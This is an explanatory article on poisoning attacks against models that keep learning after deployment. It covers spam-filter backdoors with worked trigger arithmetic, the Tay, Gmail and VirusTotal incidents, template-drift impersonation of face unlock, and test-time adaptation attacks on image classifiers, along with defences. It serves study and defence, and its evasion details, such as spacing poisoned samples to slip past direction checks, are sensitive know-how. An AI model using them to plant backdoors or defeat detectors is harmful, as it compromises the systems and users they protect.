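# Poisoning attacks on AI models during adaptation and continuous training

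## How deployed models keep learning and how that learning can be poisoned

A poisoning attack corrupts a machine-learning model by tampering with what it learns from or with its learned parameters. The best-known version targets the data developers collect for a model's initial training, but many models keep changing long after that. A spam filter learns from recent complaints, a phone updates its stored picture of its owner's face, a company trains a language model on its own documents, and a chatbot's developer uses people's ratings to train the next version. Each of these updates gives people outside the developer's team some influence over the model, which an attacker can exploit without touching the original training set.

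Developers can't simply stop updating a model, because the conditions it has to handle keep changing. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a detector that monitors an industrial plant's sensors for signs of a cyberattack. The plant's normal readings drift, so engineers retrain the detector on recent readings. If an attacker imitates a corrupted sensor's signals while engineers collect those readings, the signals enter the training data, and the retrained detector then classifies the real attack as normal.

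*Adaptation* is any change to a model's parameters or stored templates after its first training, made to fit new data or conditions. *Continuous training* means repeatedly updating a deployed model on data that arrives during use. A model's *update channel* is the route by which new information changes it, which can be test inputs, fine-tuning data, user ratings, or updates from other devices.

### The update rule

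A model's *parameters* are the numbers inside it that determine its output. A large language model has billions of them. A small spam filter might have one per word, called the word's weight, and add up the weights of the words in a message to get a score. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)) turns the score into a probability that the message is spam. A score of zero means 50%, and anything above zero goes to the spam folder. If the word "prize" has a weight of 2.0, a message that contains it once and whose other words all have zero weight gets a probability of 88%.

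Training measures the error between that output and a *label*, the answer that somebody has supplied as correct. The *gradient* gives, for each parameter, how fast the error would grow if that parameter increased slightly. A *gradient step* moves every parameter a short way in the opposite direction to reduce the error. In this filter, a step changes the weight of each word in the message by the step size times the difference between the label (1 for spam, 0 for not spam) and the predicted probability. Suppose a user reports the prize message as "not spam" and the step size is 0.1. The weight of "prize" changes by 0.1 × (0 − 0.88) = −0.088, which lowers it to about 1.91.

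First training takes an enormous number of such steps, usually from random starting values. *Fine-tuning* takes more of them on a model that is already trained, with a smaller and more specific dataset. Either way the arithmetic has the same form:

new parameters = old parameters + step size × direction computed from incoming data

The rule also covers updates that don't use a gradient. For example, a face-recognition system can shift its stored template slightly towards each new photo it accepts, so the direction is the difference between the photo and the template. In *federated learning*, devices (the clients) compute updates on their own data and a server merges, or aggregates, them into a shared model, so the direction is the aggregated update. With an *adapter*, developers freeze the base model and apply the rule only to a small set of added parameters. The usual kind, LoRA, represents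 the change to a large matrix as the product of two thin ones. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, two thin matrices of width 8 hold about 65,000 parameters, compared with nearly 17 million in the full matrix.

### Two places to attack

An attacker can work on the right-hand side of the rule in two ways.

*Data poisoning* corrupts only the incoming data. The attacker inserts or alters examples, and the training code runs as its developers intended but computes a bad direction from them. The false report about the prize message is data poisoning. The error on one message can never exceed 1, so with a step size of 0.1 a single report can move the weight by at most 0.1, and the attacker needs many reports.

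In *model poisoning*, the attacker alters the parameters, or the update that the developer is about to merge into them, rather than the data. Someone who can write to the filter's weight file can set "prize" to −5, and a malicious client in federated learning can send an update that no honest calculation would have produced. The 0.1 limit applies only if somebody enforces it. Vassilev and colleagues describe model poisoning as an attempt to "directly modify the trained ML model to inject malicious functionality into it". They find it mostly in federated learning and in supply chains, where a developer takes a model or a component from a supplier who has tampered with it.

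Data poisoning and model poisoning can overlap. An attacker who poisons a dataset, trains a model on it and publishes the result has carried out data poisoning. But anyone who downloads that model and fine-tunes it starts from corrupted parameters, so for them it is model poisoning. Sources also define model poisoning differently. The entry *Poison AI Model* by MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attacks on computer systems, covers direct edits to the weights, training on poisoned data and further fine-tuning. The EU AI Act uses the term for attacks on pre-trained components. Here it always means tampering with parameters or with the updates merged into them.

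Two other phrases have no settled meaning in the literature. Here, "model-based poisoning" means the same as model poisoning, and "embedded fine-tuning" means fine-tuning that runs inside a deployed device or product, usually on little data and with no expert watching.

### Wrong on purpose, or useless

A single spammer would only need to lower the weight of "prize" below zero, which would take 29 false reports in a row. But honest users keep marking prize scams as spam, and each of their reports raises the weight again.

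So the attacker adds a nonsense word that nobody else writes to the messages. Honest reports keep the weight of "prize" near 2.0, but none of them contain the nonsense word, so the same 29 false reports lower its weight from zero to about −2. A prize scam that contains the nonsense word now scores just under zero and lands in the inbox, while the filter treats all other mail as before. This is a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that the model has learned, and the nonsense word is its *trigger*, the input pattern that activates it.

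The example also illustrates the quantities that researchers report. The *poison count* is 29. If the update contained 2,900 reports, the *poison rate*, the share of poisoned examples in the update, is 1%. If the attacker then sends 100 new scams with the trigger and 90 reach the inbox, the *attack success rate* is 90%. Studies define success differently, so an attack success rate means little without the study's exact definition.

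Whether the number of false reports or their share of the total matters more depends on how the filter updates. This filter takes one step per report, and no honest message contains the nonsense word, so 29 false reports have the same effect among 290,000 as among 2,900. A filter that averaged the direction over the whole batch and took a single step would dilute the false reports, so the attacker would have to keep them at a certain share of the batch.

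A backdoor is one form of *integrity attack*, which makes the model behave as the attacker chose on particular inputs while it otherwise works normally. Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation as deliberate interference that makes a system "produce predictions that align with the adversary's objective". An availability breakdown, in their terms, denies other users "timely and reliable access to its services". That is a broad definition, and it takes in attacks that waste a model's time and energy without teaching it anything. When they turn to poisoning they narrow it to indiscriminate degradation across all inputs, and *availability attack* has that narrower sense here: the model becomes too poor to be worth using. (Their third category, attacks on privacy, is a separate subject.)

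One of the earliest availability attacks targeted spam filters, and it needs no false reports. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in 2008 that an attacker with access to only 1% of the training messages could make SpamBayes, a real filter, useless. The attacker sends spam padded with many words from legitimate mail. These messages are correctly labeled as spam, but the filter learns to associate every word in them with spam and soon rejects legitimate mail too. Nelson and colleagues also built a focused version that stops a victim from receiving particular messages without affecting the rest of their mail. This version is an integrity attack, so the same channel and type of poison can cause either kind of damage.

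The distinction matters most to whoever approves updates. The natural check is to test the updated filter on a *clean holdout*, a set of trusted examples that developers keep out of training. A filter that has started to discard legitimate mail will do badly on this test, and Vassilev and colleagues note that standard performance metrics usually reveal availability poisoning. The backdoored filter will pass because no message in the holdout contains the nonsense word that activates the changed weight.

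### What the attacker can do and know

For predictive models, which classify or forecast rather than generate text or images, Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities. The right-hand column applies them to the spam filter.

| Capability | What it means | In the spam filter |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | The attacker inserts or alters some training examples | Sending messages that end up in the update |
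| Model control | The attacker alters parameters or sends malicious updates | Overwriting a word's weight |
| Testing data control | The attacker alters inputs to the deployed model | Putting the nonsense word in a new scam |
| Label limit | The attacker cannot choose the labels of poisoned examples | Other people decide what counts as spam |
| Source code control | The attacker alters the training code or a library it uses | Changing how the filter computes the direction |
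| Query access | The attacker submits inputs and sees the predictions | Mailing a test account to see where the message lands |

Unlike the other terms, "label limit" describes something the attacker lacks. Researchers call an attack under that restriction *clean-label*. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and testing data, because the trigger has to be present when the model learns it and again when the attacker wants to use it.

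Attackers differ in knowledge as well as capability. A *white-box* attacker knows the model fully. For the spam filter, that includes the weights and the step size, so the attacker can calculate in advance that 29 reports will be enough. A *grey-box* attacker knows part of this, perhaps that the filter adds up word weights but not what the weights are, and can build a similar filter to practise on. A *black-box* attacker sees only the model's answers, and has to send a few reports, email a test account to see the effect, and try again. White-box experiments show the worst case, while black-box results are closer to what an outsider could do now, so the operator of a closed service may learn little from a high white-box success rate.

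### Three incidents outside the laboratory

Poisoning requires some control over training, and Vassilev and colleagues accept that this makes it hard to carry out in the real world. They still group together three documented incidents, involving Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Google's Gmail spam filter and the malware-sharing service VirusTotal. In each case, the attackers acted after the model's release and relied on it continuing to update. The evidence is stronger for some incidents than for others, and none of the accounts below gives measurements of the model before and after the attack.

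**Tay.** Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took it offline after about 16 hours. IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) recounts that within a few hours of the launch, a post on the message board 4chan had urged users to flood the bot with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language. Tay was soon tweeting similar language. Vassilev and colleagues call this the first example of a real-world poisoning attack, and most retellings say that users taught the bot to be racist.

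It is unclear how much users taught Tay, because it also had a "repeat after me" command that let them dictate sentences for it to post under its own name. Posting a dictated sentence changes no parameters. If users relied only on this command, they exploited an unguarded feature and did not poison Tay by the definitions above.

This reading has good support. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016), based on a search of more than 96,000 of Tay's tweets, attributed many of the nastiest to copying. Security researcher Davi Ottenheimer went further in flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016), writing that the cause was "almost always dictation" in the tens of thousands of tweets he had analysed. He published only a small sample, which he described as non-random. The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) added that the "repeat after me" command looked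 hand-written rather than learned, but this was a guess made without inside knowledge of the system.

However, Microsoft did build Tay to learn. Reason quotes one of the developers on launch day as saying, "The more you talk to her the smarter she gets". The case record in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, combines the two explanations. It says the repeated phrases themselves entered Tay's training data and skewed it, after which Tay produced abuse for users who had not asked for any. The paper *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* (2025) likewise says the command made Tay both repeat a phrase and add it to its vocabulary.

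The examples are weak evidence that users changed Tay's opinions. The most commonly cited one came in an otherwise dull conversation, when a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist and Tay answered that he "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Nobody had dictated that answer, but Exploring Possibility Space points out that it reads like ordinary machine-generated text of the period, with associated words from a large body of writing dropped into the wrong slots. A bot with no exposure to trolls could have produced it. The Verge quoted two other undictated remarks, both about Caitlyn Jenner, a former athlete who is transgender. One called her a hero and a beautiful woman, and the other denied that she was a real woman. A successful campaign to shift the bot's opinions would not have produced such contradictory remarks.

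So most of the abuse was probably repetition. Tay may well have learned some of it too, but the public examples don't demonstrate this. Comparing two *checkpoints*, saved copies of a model's parameters at particular moments, could settle the question. The test would give the same neutral prompts to a checkpoint from the morning of Tay's launch and one from that night, with the repeat command switched off. Microsoft blamed a "critical oversight" but did not elaborate, as Vanian (2016) noted in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*.

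**Gmail.** The attackers' intention is much clearer in this case. Gmail users can mark a message in the spam folder as "not spam", and the filter learns from those reports. Elie Bursztein, who led anti-abuse research at Google, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as harmless, with at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. This is a prime example of an integrity attack by data poisoning at industrial scale, in which the attackers choose the labels.

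Vassilev and colleagues give a different account, in which the campaigns happened at about the same time as Tay, which was in 2016, and the attackers sent millions of emails to mislead the classifier. Both methods could have been part of one scheme, since spammers who want to report their own mail as harmless must first send it to accounts they control. The dates still don't match, and Bursztein was closer to the events. He describes attempts but never says that any of them worked. Gmail also combined several classifiers with a system that scored senders' reputations, so shifting one model would not necessarily have let spam into the inbox.

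**VirusTotal.** People upload suspicious files to VirusTotal, and security companies use the uploads to improve their detectors. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family and traced it to a burst of uploads. The files had identical compile times and were 74% to 98% similar in code. Somebody had taken one real sample and run it through a tool that rewrites a program's code to generate variants. Several security vendors labelled the variants as part of the ransomware family, even though most of them wouldn't run. MITRE dates the incident to 2020 and lists the attacker as unknown.

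This attacker chose the files and left the labelling to the vendors, which is the clean-label situation. Of the three incidents, this one gives the best evidence that poison got through the channel, because the vendors' own labels show that they accepted the files. MITRE concludes that the mutants poisoned the training data for the models that identify this family, but it gives no figure for missed ransomware or false alarms, so the effect on the vendors' detectors is unclear. The attacker's aim is also unclear. Thousands of broken files under one label might make a detector worse at recognising the real ransomware, or might just waste analysts' time.

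For measured effects one has to turn to experiments, where researchers control the update and can compare the model on either side of it.

### The update channels

The cases below involve eight channels:

- face images that a recognition system accepts and uses to update its stored templates
- unlabelled test inputs to which an image classifier adjusts as they arrive
- parameter updates that clients send to a server in federated learning
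- adapters that clients train and a server merges into a shared language model
- datasets for fine-tuning language models and agents
- users' ratings of a language model's answers
- base models that somebody else trained and the victim fine-tunes later
- training data for each new task that a model learns in sequence

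## Face recognition that updates its own templates

Face recognition on a phone or laptop usually has two parts. One is a neural network that the manufacturer trained on photos of thousands of other people. It turns each photo into a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, which is a point in a *feature space*. Photos of the same person land closer together in this space than photos of different people. The other part is the *template*, the points that the device stored when its owner enrolled. The device unlocks if the point for a new photo lies within a threshold distance of the template.

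People age, grow beards and change their glasses, so a template made at enrolment gradually stops matching its owner. *Template self-update* deals with this by adding newly accepted photos to the template. The network stays fixed, and only the stored points change. *Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) describes two versions in consumer products. Apple's Face ID adds a sample after a successful unlock if the image is good enough, or after a failed attempt if the user promptly enters the right passcode. Microsoft's Windows Hello requires a PIN or password before any update, so an attacker who doesn't know it can't update the template.

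Updating after a successful unlock is riskier because nobody confirms whose face it was. Unlike the spam filter, where a person supplied the label, the device uses its own decision to accept a photo as the label, so any photo that passes the threshold also becomes training data.

### How a template drifts

The simplest template is the average of *n* samples. For such a template the general update rule takes this form, with the weight as the step size:

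new average = old average + weight × (new sample − old average)

Suppose the template averages 10 samples, each newly accepted sample has a weight of 1/10, and the device accepts any face within a distance *t* of the average. The attacker's face lies 2*t* away, so the device rejects it. But the device will accept a doctored photo that lies exactly *t* from the average, on the straight line towards the attacker's face. This photo moves the average by *t*/10, so the next doctored photo can lie *t*/10 further out. After 10 such photos, the average has moved by *t*, and the device accepts the attacker's real face because it is now exactly *t* away.

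A fixed weight means that the device forgets something old each time it learns something new. If it keeps everything instead, the first poisoned sample has a weight of 1/11, the second 1/12, and so on. After 18 samples these fractions add up to 0.998, which is just short of the full threshold, so the attacker needs 19. The gap between the two policies widens quickly as the attacker's face gets further from the owner's:

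| Distance of the attacker's face | Samples needed, fixed weight of 1/10 | Samples needed, growing average |
|---|---|---|
| 2*t* | 10 | 19 |
| 3*t* | 20 | 68 |
| 4*t* | 30 | 201 |

In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2012) proved the general result for detectors that use the same arithmetic, raising an alarm when an input lies too far from a running average of normal inputs. In units of the alarm threshold, *i* poisoned samples can move a fixed-weight average of *n* samples by *i*/*n*, and a growing average by at most ln(1 + *i*/*n*). The number of poisoned samples an attacker needs therefore grows linearly with distance for the fixed-weight average and exponentially for the growing one. They also proved that the straight-line strategy gives the largest possible shift at each step.

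The drawback of the growing average, Kloft and Laskov point out, is that a system that remembers everything loses its ability to adapt, which was the reason for updating it. They also tried a rule that discards the stored sample nearest to the new one, hoping to preserve variety, but the drift in their simulations was still linear. In the high-dimensional feature spaces that face recognition uses, it was even faster than with the fixed-weight average.

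All of these counts assume an unbroken run of poisoned samples. In normal use, the owner also unlocks the device, and each genuine photo pulls the average back, more strongly the further it has moved. For a fixed-weight average, Kloft and Laskov showed that the expected shift levels off at ν/(1 − ν) thresholds, where ν is the attacker's share of the updates. An attacker who supplies 20% of the updates can expect to move the average by only a quarter of a threshold, however long the attack lasts. Moving it by a full threshold, as in the example above, requires half of all updates.

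Results closely matched this cap in an experiment on real web traffic with 20 software exploits. The exploits lay only slightly outside the boundary of normal traffic, by 0.06 to 0.18 times the threshold, so the formula predicted that an attacker would need 5.5% to 15.2% of the traffic. For one exploit with a predicted minimum of 15.2%, the simulated attack succeeded at 16% and failed at 14%.

Someone who picks up a colleague's phone for ten minutes supplies every update during that time, so the attacker's share is 100% and the cap gives no protection. The cap helps much more against someone who gets one try every few days.

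### Impersonating the owner, or locking them out

In 2012, Biggio, Fumera and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Adaptive Biometric Systems* that this kind of drift works on faces. They took 60 webcam photos of each of 40 people and built a simple recognition system that compared each new photo with an average of 10 photos. They assumed the attacker knew everything about the system, including the victim's template, and could show the camera fake faces printed on paper. They simulated the attack for all 1,560 pairs of attacker and victim.

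Before the attack, the system accepted an impostor's photo about 1% of the time. With the fixed-weight rule, five fake faces raised the acceptance rate for the attacker's ordinary photos to between 10% and 20%, and ten raised it to nearly 50% for most victims. After five, the owners noticed almost no change. After ten, the system rejected most owners much more often than before, and it accepted the attacker more often than the owner. The same attack therefore violated integrity, by admitting an impostor, and later availability, by rejecting the owner.

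For one pair that they describe in detail, it took 20 fake faces to replace the victim's average face with the attacker's. At a tenth of a threshold per step, the two people were about two thresholds apart, like the pair in the worked example. The attacker could get in before the replacement was complete, since the system accepted 40% of the attacker's photos after ten fakes.

A stricter threshold for updates offers limited protection. Biggio and colleagues set theirs so tightly that no impostor in their tuning data could trigger an update. Most people's templates then never updated in normal operation, but the attack still worked because an attacker who knows the threshold can place each sample just inside it. A tighter threshold makes each step smaller and the attack longer, but it may stop the template from adapting to changes in its owner's face well before it stops the attacker. With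 five enrolment photos instead of ten, the attacker needed half as many fakes.

The lock-out happened because each person had only one averaged template, so moving it towards the attacker also moved it away from the owner. Roli, Biggio and Fumera (2013), in *Pattern Recognition Systems under Attack*, call this a side effect and suggest storing several templates per person to reduce it. An attacker can also cause a lock-out deliberately, by filling the template with images that look nothing like the victim. Biggio, Didaci and colleagues (2013), in *Poisoning attacks to compromise face templates*, found that poisoning could still succeed with several templates per person, with other ways of comparing faces, and with an attacker who knew less. In an example from Roli and colleagues, the attacker doesn't know the victim's template and starts from a similar photo, perhaps from a social network.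 This attacker needed 14 fake faces to replace a template made from five photos, more than an attacker with full knowledge needed.

These early systems used a face-recognition method that neural networks have since surpassed. In *Fishy Faces*, Garofalo, Rimmer and colleagues applied the attack to FaceNet, a modern neural network, and undermined a login system by adding a single crafted image to the training data of its final classifier.

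Lovisotto and colleagues raise a good objection to all of this work. An attacker who can submit any image to the system could unlock the device immediately with a picture of the owner, so they would not need to poison the template.

### A single photo and coloured glasses

Their own attacker is much more limited. The attacker can hold the device and look into its camera, but can't feed it digital images, edit the template or the network, or be present at enrolment. They have one photo of the victim that the system would accept, but don't know which photos are in the template. In the white-box version, they also know the network, the matching rule and the threshold.

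The attacker wears glasses with coloured frames. An optimisation program chooses the colours so that the network places the attacker's face closer to the victim's in feature space. Each pair brings the face just close enough for the device to accept it, while still pulling the template towards the attacker. The attacker makes a new pair for each step, and at the end can log in without glasses. Glasses that worked perfectly from the start would be ordinary impersonation, and the attacker would have to wear them at every login.

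The attacker can't see where the threshold lies around the victim's template, so it is hard to know how much disguise to use. The number of attempts may also be limited. Face ID, for example, asks for a passcode after five failures. The attacker therefore rehearses on other people's faces to learn how much disguise the system typically requires. After the attacker had rehearsed on ten pairs of people, the system accepted between 79% and 83% of the samples chosen this way.

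Lovisotto and colleagues tested three networks (FaceNet, VGG16 and ResNet-50) with three matching rules. The first measures the distance to the average of the stored samples, the second measures the distance to the nearest one, and the third uses a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the samples. Each template began with 10 photos, and the system added every face it accepted and never discarded any. The researchers used 1,000 pairs of attacker and victim, and counted an attack as successful once the system accepted at least half of the attacker's photos without glasses. The table gives the share of successful attacks after one, three and ten attempts, including failed ones, when all stored samples have equal weight.

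| Matching rule | FaceNet | VGG16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the average | 1%, 9%, 77% | 4%, 19%, 85% | 2%, 20%, 97% |
| Distance to the nearest sample | 40%, 93%, 95% | 61%, 98%, 100% | 38%, 95%, 96% |
| One-class support vector machine | 6%, 35%, 81% | 9%, 42%, 94% | 9%, 54%, 87% |

They also tried giving recent samples more weight. Across all the combinations, the success rate after ten attempts ranged from 71% to 100%, which is the basis for their headline figure of over 70%. The extra weight mostly sped up the early stages, as expected from the drift arithmetic. With FaceNet and the average rule, for instance, it raised the success rate after three attempts from 9% to 55%.

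Ten samples can move a growing average by at most 0.67*t*, so the faces of attackers who succeeded in ten attempts must have been within about 1.7*t* of the victim's template. The worked example needed 19 attempts with a growing average because it assumes a greater distance in feature space than there can be between real strangers.

The nearest-sample rule did so badly because it has no averaging to limit how far the template moves. Once the device has stored a poisoned sample at distance *t* from the owner's face, it accepts anything within *t* of that sample, including a face 2*t* from the owner's. In the worked example, a single sample would be enough. Storing several templates per person, as advised, makes a lock-out less likely, but for the same reason it can make impersonation faster if a match with any one of them unlocks the device.

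The owners of the poisoned templates would hardly have noticed the attack, because the rate at which the system rejected them barely changed. In an earlier experiment, that rate passed 40% after five poisoned samples and 90% after ten. Lovisotto and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the earlier system having a smaller enrolment set and discarding old samples. Their own system kept the owner's original photos, so it continued to recognise the owner as well as the attacker. Keeping old samples therefore protected availability but also hid the loss of integrity.

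### Attacking a network the attacker can't inspect

The attack is much weaker if the attacker doesn't have the victim's network and has to design the glasses on a substitute. Success after ten attempts then fell to around 15%, ranging from 5% to 30% depending on the pair of networks and the matching rule. The attack often failed even when the two networks shared an architecture. Glasses designed on the standard FaceNet worked in 22% to 27% of cases against a FaceNet trained on different photos, but only 9% to 14% the other way round.

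Nearly all of these failures happened at the start. For 85% of the pairs, the optimisation never produced a face that the target system would accept. For only 2%, the system accepted some samples but the attacker then ran out of attempts. The drift therefore works about as well as before if the attacker can get it started, so better methods for fooling unknown networks would also strengthen the poisoning attack.

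Even the 15% figure probably overstates how often the attack would work in practice. In the black-box tests, the attacker still practiced on the target system, which requires unrestricted access to a copy of it and as many failed attempts as needed. The experiments also added the glasses digitally to existing photos, instead of having someone wear a printed pair in front of a phone, where lighting, camera noise and checks for a live face would make the attack harder. The results show that modern face networks don't prevent template drift, but the experiments didn't measure a success rate against Face ID or any other product.

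### Looking for updates that keep pointing the same way

An attacker has to move the template towards one particular face, so the poisoned samples should all lie in roughly the same direction from the owner's average. The owner's real photos should scatter more. Lovisotto and colleagues built a detector on this idea. For each update, it finds the direction from the owner's average to the new sample and computes the cosine of the angle between that direction and the previous update's. A cosine near 1 means that the two updates point in nearly the same direction, and the device removes them if the cosine exceeds a set limit.

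Some legitimate changes also have a consistent direction. If the owner grows a moustache, every new photo shifts the same way. The researchers tested the detector on more than 1.1 million legitimate updates, in sequences where the owner had facial hair, wore glasses, held a similar pose or was of a similar age. They report the *equal error rate*, which is the error rate when the detector is set to wrongly flag the same share of legitimate updates as it misses of poisoned ones. It was between 4% and 8% for most of these changes and between 11% and 15% for glasses, since sunglasses in particular shift a face very predictably. With all the changes combined, it was 7.7% for FaceNet, 7.9% for ResNet-50 and 5.4% for VGG16.

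At that setting, the detector caught more than 99% of attacks by the second poisoned sample, when the system still accepted fewer than 6% of the attacker's bare-faced photos. This is better than the single-comparison error rate would suggest, so the first steps of an attack are presumably the easiest to catch. The published figures are for the average rule. Under the nearest-sample rule, 38% to 61% of attacks had already succeeded after one sample, before there was a second arrow to compare.

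The drawback is that the device discards roughly one in thirteen of the owner's legitimate updates. That seems acceptable for a phone, where losing an update does little harm and the owner will soon provide another.

A more serious weakness is that the detector only compares neighbouring updates, and the tests used unbroken runs of poisoned samples. An attacker could inject one sample, wait for the owner to unlock the phone a few times, and then inject another, so that no two poisoned samples were next to each other. The attacker could also add some sideways movement to each step so that the directions of the updates match less closely. Wang (2020) developed a similar "frog-boiling" attack on systems that recognise people by their typing rhythm. It combines slow changes with random variation to get past the classifier, and Wang's proposed defence also looks for correlation between successive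 samples.

Other defences measure the size of the drift. In *Secure Machine Learning Against Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, Russu (2017) restores an earlier template if the average has moved too far over the last few updates. In his demonstration, this stopped an attack after four poisoned samples. He accepts that an attacker could evade it by taking smaller steps, but notes that the attack would then need far more samples. Lovisotto and colleagues add that a limit on distance would also block an owner whose appearance has really changed. Kloft and Laskov suggest stopping updates when the system starts rejecting too many normal inputs, but this doesn't suit phones well. It needs a held-out set of clean photos of the owner, which a phone doesn't normally have, and the rejection rate hardly changed in the glasses attack.

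However, an attacker who waits to hide between the owner's updates also gives those updates time to pull the average back, and taking smaller steps further limits how far the attacker can move a fixed-weight average. The direction check therefore counters the quick attack, and the owner's ordinary use limits the slow one. The nearest-sample rule lacks this second protection, because a poisoned sample stays in the template at full strength no matter how often the owner logs in.

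### Recent work on faces and voices

Two papers from 2026 bear on the assumption that the attacker doesn't know the victim's template. In *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results*, Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2026) recovered face templates using only a system's accept and reject decisions, even when encryption protected the templates. Face images they generated from the recovered templates passed the system more than 98% of the time. *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?* (2026) cut the number of queries for this kind of attack by over 80%. An attacker with the exact template could plan each poisoning step with much less guesswork. However, Rahimi and colleagues' method requires the attacker to submit many chosen templates directly to the matcher. A phone that only takes input from its camera and asks for a passcode after five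 failures is therefore a poor target compared with a remote login server without those limits.

Recent work on voice recognition has concentrated on poisoning the data that developers use to train the network, rather than template updates. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) describes an attack that used voice-conversion software to poison 1% of the training data and had a 99.94% success rate. Such attacks are harder when the victim enrols after training, because the attacker has no recordings under the victim's name to poison. *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* (2025) describes a way around this, which is to poison the recordings of a training speaker who sounds like the victim. Neither attack depends on the voiceprint changing after enrolment, but some voiceprints do change. According to Lovisotto and colleagues, Apple's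 Siri added newly accepted samples to its users' voiceprints.

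## Image classifiers that adapt to the inputs they receive

In *test-time adaptation*, a neural network changes while people are using it, to cope with conditions that its training photos didn't cover. A phone that updates its owner's template doesn't change its neural network. In *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, Cong, He and colleagues (2023) tested a standard image classifier under such conditions. It recognised 93% of ordinary test photos, but only 65% after the researchers added artificial fog and 19% after they altered the contrast. After adapting to ten batches of foggy photos, it recognised more than 80% of them.

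Nobody labels the incoming photos, so the classifier has to learn from its own predictions. Anyone who can submit a photo therefore has some influence over how it classifies other people's photos.

### How the classifier adapts

Researchers have tried most of the attacks below on TENT (short for test entropy minimisation), which changes the classifier in two ways for each batch of images.

It starts with the *normalisation statistics*. Inside the network, a feature is a number that measures how strongly some pattern, such as a vertical edge, appears in an image. Many networks rescale each feature before using it:

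rescaled value = scale × (value − mean) ÷ standard deviation + shift

An ordinary classifier normalizes features with a mean and standard deviation saved from training. TENT recalculates both from the current batch. If fog lowers a feature by 2 units in every photo, it also lowers the batch's mean by 2 units, so subtracting the mean cancels the fog's effect.

TENT then takes a gradient step to make the classifier more confident. For each image, the classifier gives every class *j* a probability *p_j*. The *entropy* of these probabilities measures how unsure it is:

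H = −Σ p_j log p_j

With natural logarithms, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 have an entropy of 1.03, while 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 have an entropy of 0.39. Complete certainty has an entropy of zero. TENT averages the entropy over the batch and moves the scales and shifts in the direction that lowers this average. All other parameters stay frozen. To save time, it doesn't run the batch through the network again, so the new scales and shifts first affect the predictions for the next batch.

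The formula doesn't use the correct answer. The step makes the classifier more confident in its existing predictions, which helps if they were mostly right and reinforces its mistakes if they weren't.

### Why one person's images affect another's results

Suppose a cloud service puts 200 images from different people into one batch. For some feature, 180 of them have an average value of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An attacker submits the other 20, which have the same standard deviation but an average of 5. These 20 images raise the batch mean from 0 to 0.5 (20 × 5 ÷ 200) and the standard deviation from 1 to about 1.8.

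Somebody else's image with a value of 1 would have kept that value after rescaling with a scale of 1 and a shift of 0. It now comes out at (1 − 0.5) ÷ 1.8, or about 0.28. An image with a value of 0.4 comes out slightly negative, and many networks replace negative values with zero, which removes the feature from that image. A real network has thousands of these features in dozens of layers, and an attacker can push each one in a chosen direction.

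This distortion ends with the batch, because the next batch has its own mean. But the poisoned images also contribute to the average entropy, so through the gradient step they influence the scales and shifts that the classifier carries forward. An attacker can therefore aim to cause errors on images in the same batch or lasting errors on later ones. Much of the disagreement over how dangerous these attacks are comes from confusing these two effects.

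### The first attacks

*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Distribution Invading Attack (DIA), which aims to cause immediate damage. It assumes the attacker knows the model's current parameters and can read everyone else's images in the batch, perhaps as a malicious insider. A program repeatedly adjusts the pixels of the attacker's images, recalculates the batch statistics and checks whether the victim's image has moved closer to the label the attacker wants. The program mostly ignores the gradient step, so the attacker doesn't need to know which adaptation method the service uses.

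The tests used standard sets of photos with artificial noise, blur, fog and similar corruptions. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C contain small photos in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet-C contains larger ones in 1,000 classes. In each batch of 200 images, Wu and colleagues picked one image and one wrong label at random. The attack did not alter that image, and it succeeded if the classifier gave the image the chosen label. Against TENT on CIFAR-10-C, 10 malicious images succeeded 23% of the time and 40 succeeded 84% of the time. On ImageNet-C, 10 succeeded 99% of the time.

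The attack was less effective on a network with 16 normalisation layers than on one with 28 (65% against 84% for TENT on CIFAR-10-C), as expected if the normalisation statistics are the weak point. When the same method was used to cause errors in general, 20 malicious images raised the error rate on other users' images from 45% to 75% on ImageNet-C.

Cong and colleagues aimed to cause lasting damage with much less information. Their attacker can't see the model's parameters, its outputs or other people's images, but knows the adaptation method and has photos similar to the training data. The attacker trains a substitute model on these photos and alters images to make the substitute's predictions as uncertain as possible. When the real classifier adapts to make its predictions on such images more confident, it adjusts its parameters in a harmful direction.

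In their most striking result, 10 poisoned images in a row cut a classifier's accuracy from 76.20% to 41.83%. The classifier used test-time training, a method older than TENT that updates most of the network after every image. It rotates the image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and trains the network to recognise the rotation, so the attacker makes images whose rotation is hard to recognise. When poisoned images made up 10% of a mixed stream, accuracy fell by 6 percentage points. The first result is therefore a poor guide to what happens when other people are also using the service.

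Attackers could disrupt one adaptation method, DUA, using images with random noise, and didn't need a substitute model. DUA keeps a running average of the normalisation statistics that carries over from one image to the next, so in this case corrupted statistics do outlast the batch.

### The dispute over realistic assumptions

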